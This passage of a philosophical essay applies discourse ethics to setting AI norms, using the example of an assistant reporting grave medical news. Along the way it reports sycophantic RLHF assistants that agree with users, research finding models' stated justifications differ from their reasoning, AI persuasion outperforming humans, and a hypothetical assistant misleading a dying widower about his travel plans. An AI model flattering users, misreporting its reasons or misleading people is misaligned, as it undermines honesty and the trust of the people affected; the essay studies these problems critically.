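Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine serves the preferences people bring with them, whereas deliberation should help people form their preferences. The design gives him some support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly, so the machine relies heavily on preference aggregation. But participants' positions changed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the process only maximises fixed preferences. His charge that the machine has a utilitarian idea of fairness is weaker, because it is based on a 2022 predecessor that chose the statement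 with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version counts rankings and never adds up strengths of feeling.

His third complaint is that a machine built to produce agreed statements seems to have failed if people discover that their positions are irreconcilable. Habermas, by contrast, called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article and asked participants only to be open to it. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this complaint in the 2026 paper, first presented in April 2025. They say a statement can describe both where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and they treat every statement as a proposal that people may reject.

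The same paper, however, defines "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. This is a sensible goal for a meeting with other business to get to, but it is much weaker than the *Einverständnis* that (D) requires. The grandfather could agree that "Wishes" fairly described where the group had got to and still think it a bad rule for an assistant. By the team's own definition, then, high endorsement of a statement doesn't show that people accept the norm in it, so the name is an overstatement.

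Other critics worry about what happens to the people involved. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but wants AI to strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Volpe thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Tessler and colleagues concede that digital mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, and that a policy people support in principle can fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

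In another design, people deliberate with each other while software moderates. Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls uses an automated moderator, and in a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Software that allocates speaking time influences content less than software that writes the conclusion, and participants can still question each other directly, so the grandfather can still ask the mother his question.

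The evidence for the Habermas Machine comes mainly from paid participants with nothing at stake. Tessler and colleagues (2026) still list basic questions as open, including whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions depend on the result, and whether the machine could keep their trust once politicians attacked it. They also note that participants could learn to misstate their opinions to influence the statement the machine writes.

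The groups had at most five members, so it is also unknown how well the method would work at a larger scale. With a thousand people, the team warns, the machine might produce short, bland statements, and it would be hard to check whether it had invented an opinion. They suggest seating people at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But suppose 100 of the thousand share the widower's dread of knowing, and one of them sits at each table. Every table might soften its statement slightly for that person. The statements going into the next stage would then be alike, and none would express the view those 100 people share.

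### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can produce several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write a slate, a short list of statements that proportionally represents a population's opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) credits this work with giving AI-mediated deliberation a theoretical foundation, because the method comes with a guarantee about who the slate represents.

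Suppose 100 people write about how an assistant should handle grave news, and the organisers want four statements, so each should represent 25 people. Fifty people want full disclosure, 25 want the assistant to ask first, and 25 want relatives to break the news. If the organisers chose the four most popular statements, all four could be versions of full disclosure. The 25 who favour relatives might rate each of these 1 out of 5, although all of them would rate "Relatives should break the news" 5.

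The guarantee rules this out. With n people and k statements, the method assigns about n/k people to each statement. A slate fails if, for some score, at least n/k people would all rate the same missing statement at or above that score and their assigned statements below it. In the example, a slate with two statements on disclosure, one on asking and one on relatives passes if everybody gives their assigned statement a 5.

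Because the organisers don't seek a single statement, they don't need wording vague enough for everyone. They also learn that a quarter of the people want relatives to break the news and all endorse the same statement of that view, which a single winning statement would hide. The slate would make a good agenda for a meeting, since each group would know which position it had to answer.

It wouldn't tell the developer what the assistant should do with tonight's scan. The guarantee also doesn't cover small groups. Ten people who dread the question in "Ask" aren't guaranteed a place on a slate of four, though they would be on a slate of ten. (U) protects even a single person who couldn't accept a norm, which no slate of reasonable length can do. The guarantee also assumes that a language model can predict people's scores and write the statement a group would like best. If the model misreads the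 widower, as in the simulated vote, the guarantee applies to the views it predicted for him rather than his actual ones.

The Habermas Machine could borrow from this approach. Tessler and colleagues want its candidate statements to reflect the range of opinion in a group, but the 2024 version only prevented duplicates.

### Models that speak for people

Even a perfect mediator needs people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* identifies human attention as the remaining limit on systems like the Habermas Machine and proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. The grandfather might brief a model once and let it argue with models representing the mother and the widower.

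This resembles Habermas's advocatory discourse, in which participants speak for people who can't attend, except that the grandfather is alive and could check what his advocate said. A model can make his case but can't be convinced for him. If it concedes that the mother needs time to choose a guardian, he hasn't accepted that point until he has followed the argument himself and found it good, which requires the reading that delegation was meant to spare him. Delegation is better suited to finding out which arguments are worth his time.

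Some proposals go further and leave people out of the deliberation. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, discuss a proposal by Levine and colleagues for an AI system to model the counterarguments of affected people before it acts. They call this a "soft" version of Habermas's programme and note that Habermas held to the hard version, in which those people take part themselves. They also cite Flechtner (2026), who found that simulations by current models fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

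Minority views are the most likely to be lost in a simulation, and an overall accuracy score can hide this. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want to know their prognosis and 20 don't. A simulator that always answers "I would want to know" is 80% accurate but wrong about all 20 people who don't.

Tessler and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages. They add that the predictions may favour people who express themselves well, and that homogeneous training data can make a model less accurate about people it doesn't represent. The volunteers who trained the Habermas Machine included too few people over 65, the age group in the Los Angeles survey about terminal illness. The machine performed equally well with a representative sample of the UK, which is reassuring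 about the average participant, but the team says it needs targeted tests on particular groups. They also suggest showing participants the model's predictions so that they can correct them, which requires real participants rather than simulated ones.

A simulated public can still be useful to a developer if it is used only to add objections. If a model playing the widower objects that the question in "Ask" gives the diagnosis away, the developer can ask real patients about it. If the model raises no objection, the developer has learned very little, because real widowers may object for reasons that nobody has written down.

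### Can a chatbot take part in an argument?

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots don't qualify as communicative agents in Habermas's sense. Such an agent can reflect on the norms it acts on and change its behaviour because it has come to see them differently, whereas a chatbot only adapts its behaviour to what users type. When the grandfather concedes a point to the mother, he takes on a commitment that she can hold him to next week. A chatbot that types "You're right, patients should decide" produces a sentence that fits the conversation but makes no such commitment.

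This seems right about assent, though it matters less for reasons. A chatbot won't die of cancer or nurse a parent, so its "yes" shouldn't count under (D). But if a chatbot points out that "Family" would make good news worthless too, the participants can check the reasoning for themselves.

Monti's second, more troubling point is that people work out what they need and want by putting it into words, and a chatbot that helps them do so gradually changes which words come to mind. He warns of "linguistic value capture", a form of domination in which whoever controls the models spreads a particular moral vocabulary through public debate. For example, the daughter who said that her mother would turn her face to the wall might ask a chatbot to help her write an opinion, and submit a paragraph about "emotional readiness" and "patient autonomy". Human note-takers also change people's words, but they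 don't all do it in the same way. Millions of people might use the same few models, and the resulting similarity in their opinions could look like a shared interest.

Discourse ethics also requires sincerity, and there is some evidence about the sincerity of models. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without an obvious right answer. For each verdict, another model identified the type of argument used, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the critical questions that this type invites. Two models then scored the answers on whether their claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The answers scored well above the minimum on every measure.

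The researchers applied this test separately to the reasoning a model produced before its verdict and to the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The reasoning also held up better under questioning than the justification. A person who decides for one reason and gives another may be insincere or may just be explaining the decision badly, and the same uncertainty applies to the models. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasoning is not a dependable record of how a model reached its answer either. Still, if the other participants had to question a hospital's representative twice to find out why the hospital wanted "Family", they would have good reason to be cautious.

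### Agreeing too easily

Before any mediator collects opinions, many participants will have discussed their views with an ordinary assistant. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that RLHF trains these assistants to agree with their users, because raters often prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection. If the mother says patients must know the truth and the grandfather says families should protect the sick, the assistant gives each of them supporting reasons. Someone who read all the conversations would see a wide range of values, even though the assistant had challenged neither the mother nor the grandfather.

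Vishwarupe and colleagues instead want assistants to mark the limits of any view they express, point out where other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and change position only for a reason. They call the third behaviour "repair". Dropping an objection because the user has mentioned a new fact counts as repair, while dropping it because the user has repeated the same claim more angrily is capitulation.

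The researchers ran a small test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o and report that both tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on repair. Newer models have since replaced both, so the result is better evidence of what RLHF can do than of how today's assistants behave. Using the measure also requires someone to decide which revisions are principled. The grandfather might think "my father did it this way" is an excellent reason to revise a view about family duty, while a scorer from another background might mark it as mere insistence. The researchers raise this problem and don't claim to have solved it.

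An assistant could also be built to disagree with its user. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that gives one user a coherent opposing opinion to argue with. It is meant for disputes such as abortion, where people's positions are part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. The goal is to help users understand their own values, and movement towards the other side doesn't count as success. The paper bases its justification on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or, even if wholly false, may keep people from holding their own opinion as "dead dogma".

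Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' criticism of chatbots that try to make people more moderate also bears on the Habermas Machine. If a participant moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after talking to a chatbot, she may have reconsidered, but she may equally have been tired or have deferred to something that sounded authoritative. The rating would be the same in each case. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine has a different goal, but its eight-point fall in division comes from the same kind of before-and-after rating.

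CONSIDER might prepare the mother for a meeting, but it wouldn't replace one, because she would be arguing with a model's version of the grandfather. She could discover in private that she can't say where her right to the truth comes from, and then arrive with the reason about her children instead of the slogan.

### Agreement with a persuasive machine

All these tools depend on people being persuaded by reasons, and models have become very good at persuading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in live exchanges than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to persuade. Henselmans and colleagues conclude from this that persuasive skill may make a bad justification harder to recognise.

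Persuasion can work through reasoning, as when the mother persuaded the grandfather with a reason he could examine. A model might win arguments because it knows more relevant facts and explains them patiently, in which case the people it convinces may be better informed than before. But its skill weakens the inference from agreement to validity. Habermas can treat free agreement as a sign that a norm serves everyone because, under his conditions, only reasons could have produced it. If a system can bring most people round to whichever rule it is told to defend, their agreement reflects the choice of whoever instructed it, not whether the rule serves everyone.

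The Habermas Machine is a milder case, because nobody tells it which side to take. But it searches candidate statements for the one a group is most likely to endorse, and the researchers trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. A statement can win endorsement by answering an objection, or by being worded so that the objection no longer comes to mind. "Patients should receive news in a way that respects their wishes and their families" might please all five people at the meeting, because each would read their own rule into it. The critique stage gives an alert participant a chance to notice this, but it is less help to someone who likes the statement too much to find anything to criticise.

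To test for this, a developer could have half the groups deliberate with a model instructed to make the best honest case for "Ask", and the other half with the same model instructed to make the best honest case for "Family". If most people in both halves chose "Ask", the reasons for it would have held up against a strong case for "Family". If each half chose the rule its model had defended, the developer would have measured how persuasive the model was, but would still not know which rule the participants could accept.

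## Who must be included, who decides, and who applies the rules?

Suppose both halves of that experiment choose "Ask", so their agreement doesn't depend on which rule the model defended. The developer could still end up passing off a partial view as everyone's, because people with a stake in the rule may have been in neither half. The developer may also change or ignore the participants' decision. And the assistant will encounter cases nobody discussed, where something other than "Ask" determines the reply.

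### Who counts as affected?

(D) requires that everyone affected could accept a norm, but it leaves open who is affected. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those who are subject to the decision, and the affinity principle to those who share national, social or cultural ties. A patient who uses the medical assistant is subject to its rules. The night nurse who takes calls from frightened patients isn't subject to them, but they affect her, so (D) includes her.

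A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because somebody must first decide who may vote. The all-affected principle doesn't solve this by itself, because who is affected depends partly on the result. For example, relatives will have to break the news if a panel adopts "Family", but not if it adopts "Tell". Nobody can list the affected people until the panel has decided, and its decision depends on who its members are. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In principle, this gives virtually everyone in the world a say on almost everything.

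Many readers take that conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. The conclusion is less absurd for a company that offers one model in most countries, since its choice of rule can affect people around the world. The company couldn't include everyone in a deliberation, but (D) requires that a norm withstand their objections, not that each of them vote on it. An objection shared by a thousand people would carry more weight in a vote, but it is still only one reason against the norm. A developer therefore has to find the positions from which people might object, which takes fewer participants but is hard to do in advance.

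People who never use the assistant are the easiest to miss. A developer has its users' ratings and complaints, and dissatisfied users can sometimes switch to another product. The developer hears much less from non-users it affects, such as a nurse, or a mother whose daughter types the questions for her. It may hear nothing from patients whose hospital has stopped training doctors to give bad news because software now delivers it.

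In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle unsatisfactory. He argues that setting boundaries means considering together where and to whom decisions apply, who belongs to the deciding body, and which issues it may decide. This advice is useful to a developer convening a panel. If the panel may discuss only how an AI assistant words bad news, patients and doctors might be enough. If it may also discuss whether a hospital should leave such conversations to an assistant, nurses need to be included too. A company can make a panel of only patients and doctors look complete by keeping that second question off the agenda.

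### Advocates for people who can't attend

Arrhenius mentions in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies could represent people who can't take part in a decision that will affect them, such as future generations. How well this works depends partly on who chooses the proxies. Lafont (2017) observes in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that people can sensibly trust an organisation that shares their interests and values. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty can't also trust a business lobby that recommends the opposite. By the same reasoning, the widower could accept an advocate from a patients' group he had joined and could leave. He has much less reason to trust a bioethicist the developer appointed to speak for "patients who prefer not to know".

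People who aren't yet born can't choose or dismiss their advocates. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* asks whether the all-affected principle can deal with future people. It argues that the view of democracy as aggregating interests must at some point give way to an "epistemic" view, which judges a procedure by how well it finds right answers.

On the epistemic view, an advocate for future people would be more like a witness who presents evidence about lasting effects than a delegate with votes. For example, she might ask whether doctors will lose the skill of breaking bad news if they stop practising it. She can't know what people in fifty years will value, so she should be cautious about claiming that they would accept "Ask". She can more safely say that they will want to be able to change it.

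### Deferring to strangers

Lafont would object if the developer gathered these people and advocates and promised to do whatever they decided. She opposes letting mini-publics make binding political decisions for everyone else. Mini-publics are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it.

Mini-publics appeal to supporters of deliberation because they seem to filter out uninformed opinions through deliberation and mirror the population through random selection. Lafont argues that neither feature can justify giving the group power without undermining the other. If the group should decide because its judgements are better, there is no reason to require that it mirror the population, since adding experts or foreigners might improve its judgements further. The same argument would justify replacing elections. If the group should decide because its members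 are like everyone else, deliberation is a problem, because it is meant to make their opinions differ from those of people who haven't deliberated.

An outsider also can't assume that he would have joined the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 participants choose "Ask". The other 40 saw the same evidence and heard the same arguments, so the grandfather, who wasn't selected, has no reason to expect that he would have sided with the 60. If he follows them, he does what Lafont calls deferring blindly, which means accepting a decision without any reason to expect it to match what he would have concluded on reflection. He could read the group's reasons and find that he agrees, but then he would be trusting his own judgement instead of the group's.

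One reply is that people can have good reason to defer. A patient follows her doctor's advice partly because she has judged the doctor competent, and the grandfather might judge that well-informed strangers are more likely to choose a good rule. This reasoning works for factual matters, such as how often patients misread survival figures. It works less well for "Ask", because competent strangers could still reach a decision that conflicts with his values.

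A stronger reply is that company staff would otherwise make the decision. Lafont is defending citizens who can vote and campaign, but citizens don't vote on the rules of a commercial assistant. The grandfather already defers to company staff, and he has even less reason to expect them to share his outlook than to expect it of a mini-public's members. Giving the decision to a mini-public would therefore take no power away from the public. But it would be misleading for the company to announce that the people had chosen "Ask". Lafont calls it usurpation to present a mini-public's conclusions as the voice of the people after deliberation has changed its members' views.

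She also argues that a policy lasts only if the wider public comes to support it. In an example she takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, lenient sentencing works well until an offender who avoided prison commits a horrific crime, and politicians exploit the outrage. Pettit would give control of sentencing to a commission that includes representatives of the public. Lafont answers that a decision made without the public invites a backlash, whereas politicians couldn't easily bring back the death penalty in Europe because most citizens there have made up their minds against it. A newspaper story about one patient's terrible night could turn people against "Ask" in the same way.

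She prefers to use mini-publics to reopen public debate. If a representative group comes to share a minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can use that result to challenge the majority. For example, an organization for patients who would rather not know could cite such a result against a developer that had adopted "Tell", without asking anyone to treat it as final.

### How much power has the public had?

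In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya and colleagues define levels for how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. These levels offer a way to check a company's claims about public control. The right-hand column applies them to grave news.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no formal role | Staff choose "Ask" |
| 1 | Informs the company, which sets the question and interprets the answer | A panel recommends "Ask", and staff decide what to do about it |
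| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a process or criteria fixed in advance | The panel writes the rule, and the company may reject it only on grounds it has already stated |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, provided it is feasible and within the agreed remit | The company must adopt the panel's rule |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and makes binding decisions | A new panel meets before the release of each new model |
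| 5 | Also decides when and how to use public processes, within a system of checks and balances | Public bodies decide which rules need a panel and how it should work |

By this measure, developers have given the public little power. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's Polis exercise arguably moved from level 0 to level 1, and that Anthropic used one of the resulting clauses to train a released model. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's community forums at level 1. OpenAI's survey in 19 countries would also belong there, since its own reviewers chose which proposals to adopt.

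The most powerful body they mention is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings on individual posts are level 4, but its policy advice is only level 1. It was never meant to be democratically representative, so its power doesn't amount to public control.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding commitment to a badly run process would lock in its mistakes. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can carry out their decisions, and whether the wider public knows about the process and accepts it. Lafont's objection matters most from level 3 upwards, where the grandfather has to live with the panel's decision even if its reasons don't persuade him.

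### The case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call has weak grounds because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimation, meaning that its supporters haven't shown that these decisions need the public's authorisation. For example, nobody expects a publisher to hold a public vote before releasing a medical handbook, and decisions about an AI assistant's tone may not need one either.

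Himmelreich also argues that broad participation duplicates existing governance, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and is morally short-sighted. Each objection has some force in the medical case. Legislatures and courts already regulate what clinicians must tell patients. A hospice nurse who spends her evenings on consultations about chatbots has less time for other causes, and people with two jobs may not attend. A panel on AI might also perfect the wording of bad news but overlook that the hospital has too few doctors to talk to patients. Himmelreich would rather make the public institutions that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

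*Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* describes eight sceptical arguments as plausible but mistaken, though it accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Ovadya and colleagues say that governments can't do the job alone, because companies can act faster and are closer to the relevant information, AI crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. This only partly answers the charge of duplication, because a process that a company can cancel is a poor substitute for a law.

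A more convincing answer is to ask for participation less often. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision harms or benefits third parties who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The rule on grave news meets these conditions, unlike the usual length of an assistant's answers, because it affects relatives and nurses, and a patient whose hospital has adopted the assistant may have no other way to see a result that evening. If developers applied this test, Himmelreich would be right about most of an assistant's rules but not about this one.

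### Fitting a valid norm to a case

If a representative panel with binding authority adopts "Ask", someone must still apply it to particular cases. The legal theorist Klaus Günther distinguished between justifying a norm and judging whether it is appropriate to a particular case, and Habermas adopted the distinction. In a discourse of justification, people test a norm against the situations they can foresee, as (U) requires. In a discourse of application, they assume the available norms are valid, describe the case as fully as they can, and ask which norm fits all its relevant features.

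For example, a doctor should keep her patient's results confidential, and she should also prevent serious danger to others. If a pilot's scan shows a tumour that could cause a seizure in flight, the doctor may have to warn the airline. Confidentiality is still a valid norm, but it isn't the appropriate one in this case.

This division of labour lets defenders of (U) accept that valid norms have exceptions. It also gives considerable power to whoever describes the case. If that person thinks the grandfather's place in his family is irrelevant, a norm that everyone accepted could lead to replies that suit only people who make medical decisions alone.

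An AI assistant's training largely determines which features of a case affect its reply. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, approaches this through hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A principle can be clear and still leave open which facts matter, how broadly it applies, and how much weight it has against other principles. When a request is unclear, the assistant may ask a question, attempt an answer, refuse, or offer something more limited, and each response applies the principles differently.

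### Who decides when principles conflict?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An assistant should be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce their anxiety. Depending on how these principles are ranked, the best reply might assure the user that nothing is wrong, mention a possible brain tumour, or gently recommend a doctor.

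To measure how often principles leave such a choice, Buyl and colleagues used the 21 seed statements from Anthropic's Polis exercise. They applied these to two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and another called PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had chosen the better of two replies. GPT-4o judged whether each principle favoured one reply, the other, or neither. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three categories:

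- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one reply and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs, so annotators had to put one principle above another. When the principles favored neither reply, annotators had no guidance from the list. Even when the principles agreed on a reply, annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time on the Anthropic data and 14.4% on the PKU data.

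Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators weren't working from this list, so they may have had good reasons that weren't on it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The result is better evidence that a list of principles can't show which standards the annotators used.

The researchers also inferred each judge's priorities from which principles the judge favored when they conflicted. On the Anthropic data, which concerns harmful replies, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. Respect for non-Western views is the seed principle missing from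 the American public's constitution.

Training didn't reliably pass on the annotators' priorities. Reward models the team trained on the Anthropic data ordered 14 to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Two language models trained with those reward models ordered 44% and 71% of the pairs differently, and neither was closer to the annotators than before training. These were small models, and current methods may work better. But a developer can't assume that a language model has learned an order of priority just because the reward model has.

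Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", where the alignment process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. This is a form of false universality, because the public may have accepted every principle on the list while annotators or the training process determined which ones prevail when they conflict.

### The widower's cruise

Suppose the widower told the assistant during setup that he doesn't want to hear bad results and that it should give them to his son instead. A scan then shows that the widower probably has less than six months to live, and the assistant tells the son. A week later the widower types, "My sister wants to take me on a cruise. Should we go next month or next summer?"

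"Ask" covers who should receive a result, but not how to answer his question about a holiday when an honest answer would reveal a result. Saying "Next summer sounds lovely" would mislead him. "Go next month" would be good advice, but it might tell him what he asked not to know. Refusing to answer could also worry him if the assistant usually helps with travel plans. The assistant could ask whether he wants advice that takes his results into account, but that would suggest that the results matter.

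The developer has written no rule for this, so the assistant follows the model's default. If raters in training preferred cheerful replies, the assistant may recommend the summer, and do the same for every patient in his position. The panel never accepted a norm that allows an assistant to mislead dying people about their plans, but the developer could truthfully say that the assistant had followed the rule the panel approved.

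In a discourse of application, people would first ask what the widower meant, which his son might know. He may have wanted to avoid hearing a number, or to live as if nothing had changed, even if that meant missing the cruise.

They could also look for a reply that reveals nothing because everyone receives it. The assistant could advise every user with a choice of dates to go sooner, buy a refundable ticket and check the plan with their doctor if they have one. This would respect the widower's wish not to know and improve his chances of seeing his sister. If he still chose the summer, the group would have to decide whether that wish should outweigh his interest in the trip. Their answer could become a new norm for similar cases, and other people could challenge it.

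### Keeping the decisions open to correction

Publishing reasons would help outsiders find mistakes. The developer could list the positions it tried to fill on a panel and those it failed to fill, so the night nurse could see that nobody had spoken for nurses. It could also state how much power the panel has before the first meeting and explain any later veto. Razeghi suggests that, for the assistant's replies, the system or its trainers record why they put one principle above another, as a judge does in a written opinion.

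A model's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its reply, so reviewers also need to see what it does. Razeghi points out that many tests use fixed replies that somebody else wrote, whereas users receive replies the model generates. If 30% of the assistant's real replies are of a kind the test leaves out, the test could find no failures while nearly a third of patients received a bad answer. A test that offered two prewritten replies about the cruise also couldn't show how often the assistant would ask a question instead.

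Benhabib's rules let excluded people challenge a panel's membership. Appeals could also let a panel contest a veto, or let the widower's son complain about the reply on the cruise. Someone outside the company should hear these appeals, since its staff would otherwise be judging their own choices. Buyl and colleagues note that legal precedents develop gradually, which gives courts time to correct them, while a model can repeat a choice across millions of conversations at once. A successful appeal should therefore change how the assistant handles all similar cases.

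Scheduled reviews could find mistakes that the people affected don't know about, such as the misleading reply to the widower. Reviewers could interview relatives and nurses and, where patients had given permission beforehand, read a sample of conversations. The reviewers would need to include people who disagree about what a patient is owed, or they might see nothing wrong with the reply.

A fixed timetable would also stop a company from avoiding an awkward question by never convening a panel on it. The "ask" rule could expire after a few years unless a panel with new members renewed it, which would eventually give people who aren't yet born a turn to decide. To limit the burdens that worry Himmelreich, the developer could reserve scheduled renewal for rules that seriously affect people who can't opt out. The next panel on grave news could begin with the widower's question and the reply he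 received.

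## Is one shared set of norms needed?

After another panel, the mother may still be certain that the news belongs to her, and the grandfather that it belongs to the family. Several philosophers and AI researchers think a developer could still find a fair basis for the assistant's behaviour without adding up their preferences or waiting until the same reasons convince them both. Some propose norms that people accept for different reasons, or would accept under fairer conditions. Others propose letting different assistants, users or communities follow different norms.

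### Agreeing for different reasons

Gabriel takes from Rawls the idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies agree on principles for one subject, such as AI, each for their own reasons. The mother might oppose lying to patients because she thinks they have a right to the truth, and the grandfather because his religion forbids lying. Habermas would want them to examine each other's reasons, but an overlapping consensus doesn't require it.

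A developer could look for such a consensus within each country and build a different assistant for each. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point. Some practices are oppressive even though most of a society supports them, decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict, and companies can't easily divide a global technology by territory. He therefore looks for principles with worldwide support and finds human rights promising, since thinkers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points.

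Human rights may not settle much about how an AI should handle grave news. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but leave most choices open, and that rights to goods such as health care and education would give a developer more guidance but have less support. A right against violence, for example, is compatible with "Tell", "Family" and "Ask". A right to see your own medical results would rule out "Family" for patients who want to know, but the grandfather disputes that right.

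Agreement on principles can also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. The documents differed over what these principles meant and whom they applied to. "Transparency" could mean that a patient sees her scan or that a hospital publishes its software's error rate, so people might agree to a principle and leave someone else to decide what it requires. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. He would want principles that give concrete guidance and that people still endorse after seeing them in use.

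### Choosing without knowing your position

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people would not know their place in society or their moral beliefs. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want AI to help the worst off. They might choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that helps run hospitals.

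In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some members had much better positions than others. The other three members were computer programs, although in all but one study participants thought they were people. Participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant: help the members who start worst off, or collect as many trees as possible. Some chose before they learned their own position and others afterwards.

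Choosing behind the veil raised the odds of putting the worst-off first in four of the five studies, by factors of 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest. In one of those two, the researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. Some who had favoured the worst-off would now gain by switching. Within this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice predicted that choice far better than politics or attitude to risk did.

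In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable effect. That study was small, but words such as "most disadvantaged" may partly explain the results of the other studies. Participants also chose between only the two principles the researchers gave them, and everyone's success was measured in trees.

Patients' losses have no such common unit. To find the worst-off patient, someone has to compare the mother's lost months, the widower's dread, and a question that the grandfather thinks no sick man should face. A person who doesn't know which of them she will be might choose "Ask" to guard against the first two losses, because it has never occurred to her that being asked is also a loss. The experiments hid people's positions but not their moral beliefs, so they couldn't have removed this bias. Rawls's veil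 hides those beliefs too, but that leaves the chooser little basis for comparing the losses.

### Agreements that nobody has made

Contractualists judge a rule by whether the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should estimate such agreements. Bringing everyone together for each decision would take too much time and effort, so a system would choose among less demanding methods. It could simulate a negotiation between models of the people involved, work out what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply a rule people have already agreed on. They want the system to put more effort into unusual cases and high-stakes ones.

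One definition of the ideal agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each person's gain is how much better off an arrangement leaves them than they would be with no agreement, and the best arrangement is the one for which the product of these gains is largest. The system also accounts for the resources used to find that arrangement, so a long simulation is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses.

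To apply this to grave news, suppose three patients rate the rules out of 10. If they don't agree, the assistant won't read scans and everyone will wait for a doctor, an outcome each patient rates 4.

| | Mother | Widower | Grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Family | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Ask | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Only "Ask" leaves all three better off, with gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a product of 8. But if the hospital already leaves bad news to relatives, "Family" is what happens without an agreement. "Ask" would then leave the widower one point worse off and the grandfather four. Neither would have a self-interested reason to accept it, so the mother would be left with "Family", which she rates 1. The calculation is the same in both cases, but in the second it starts from the local custom and so protects the people who benefit from that custom.

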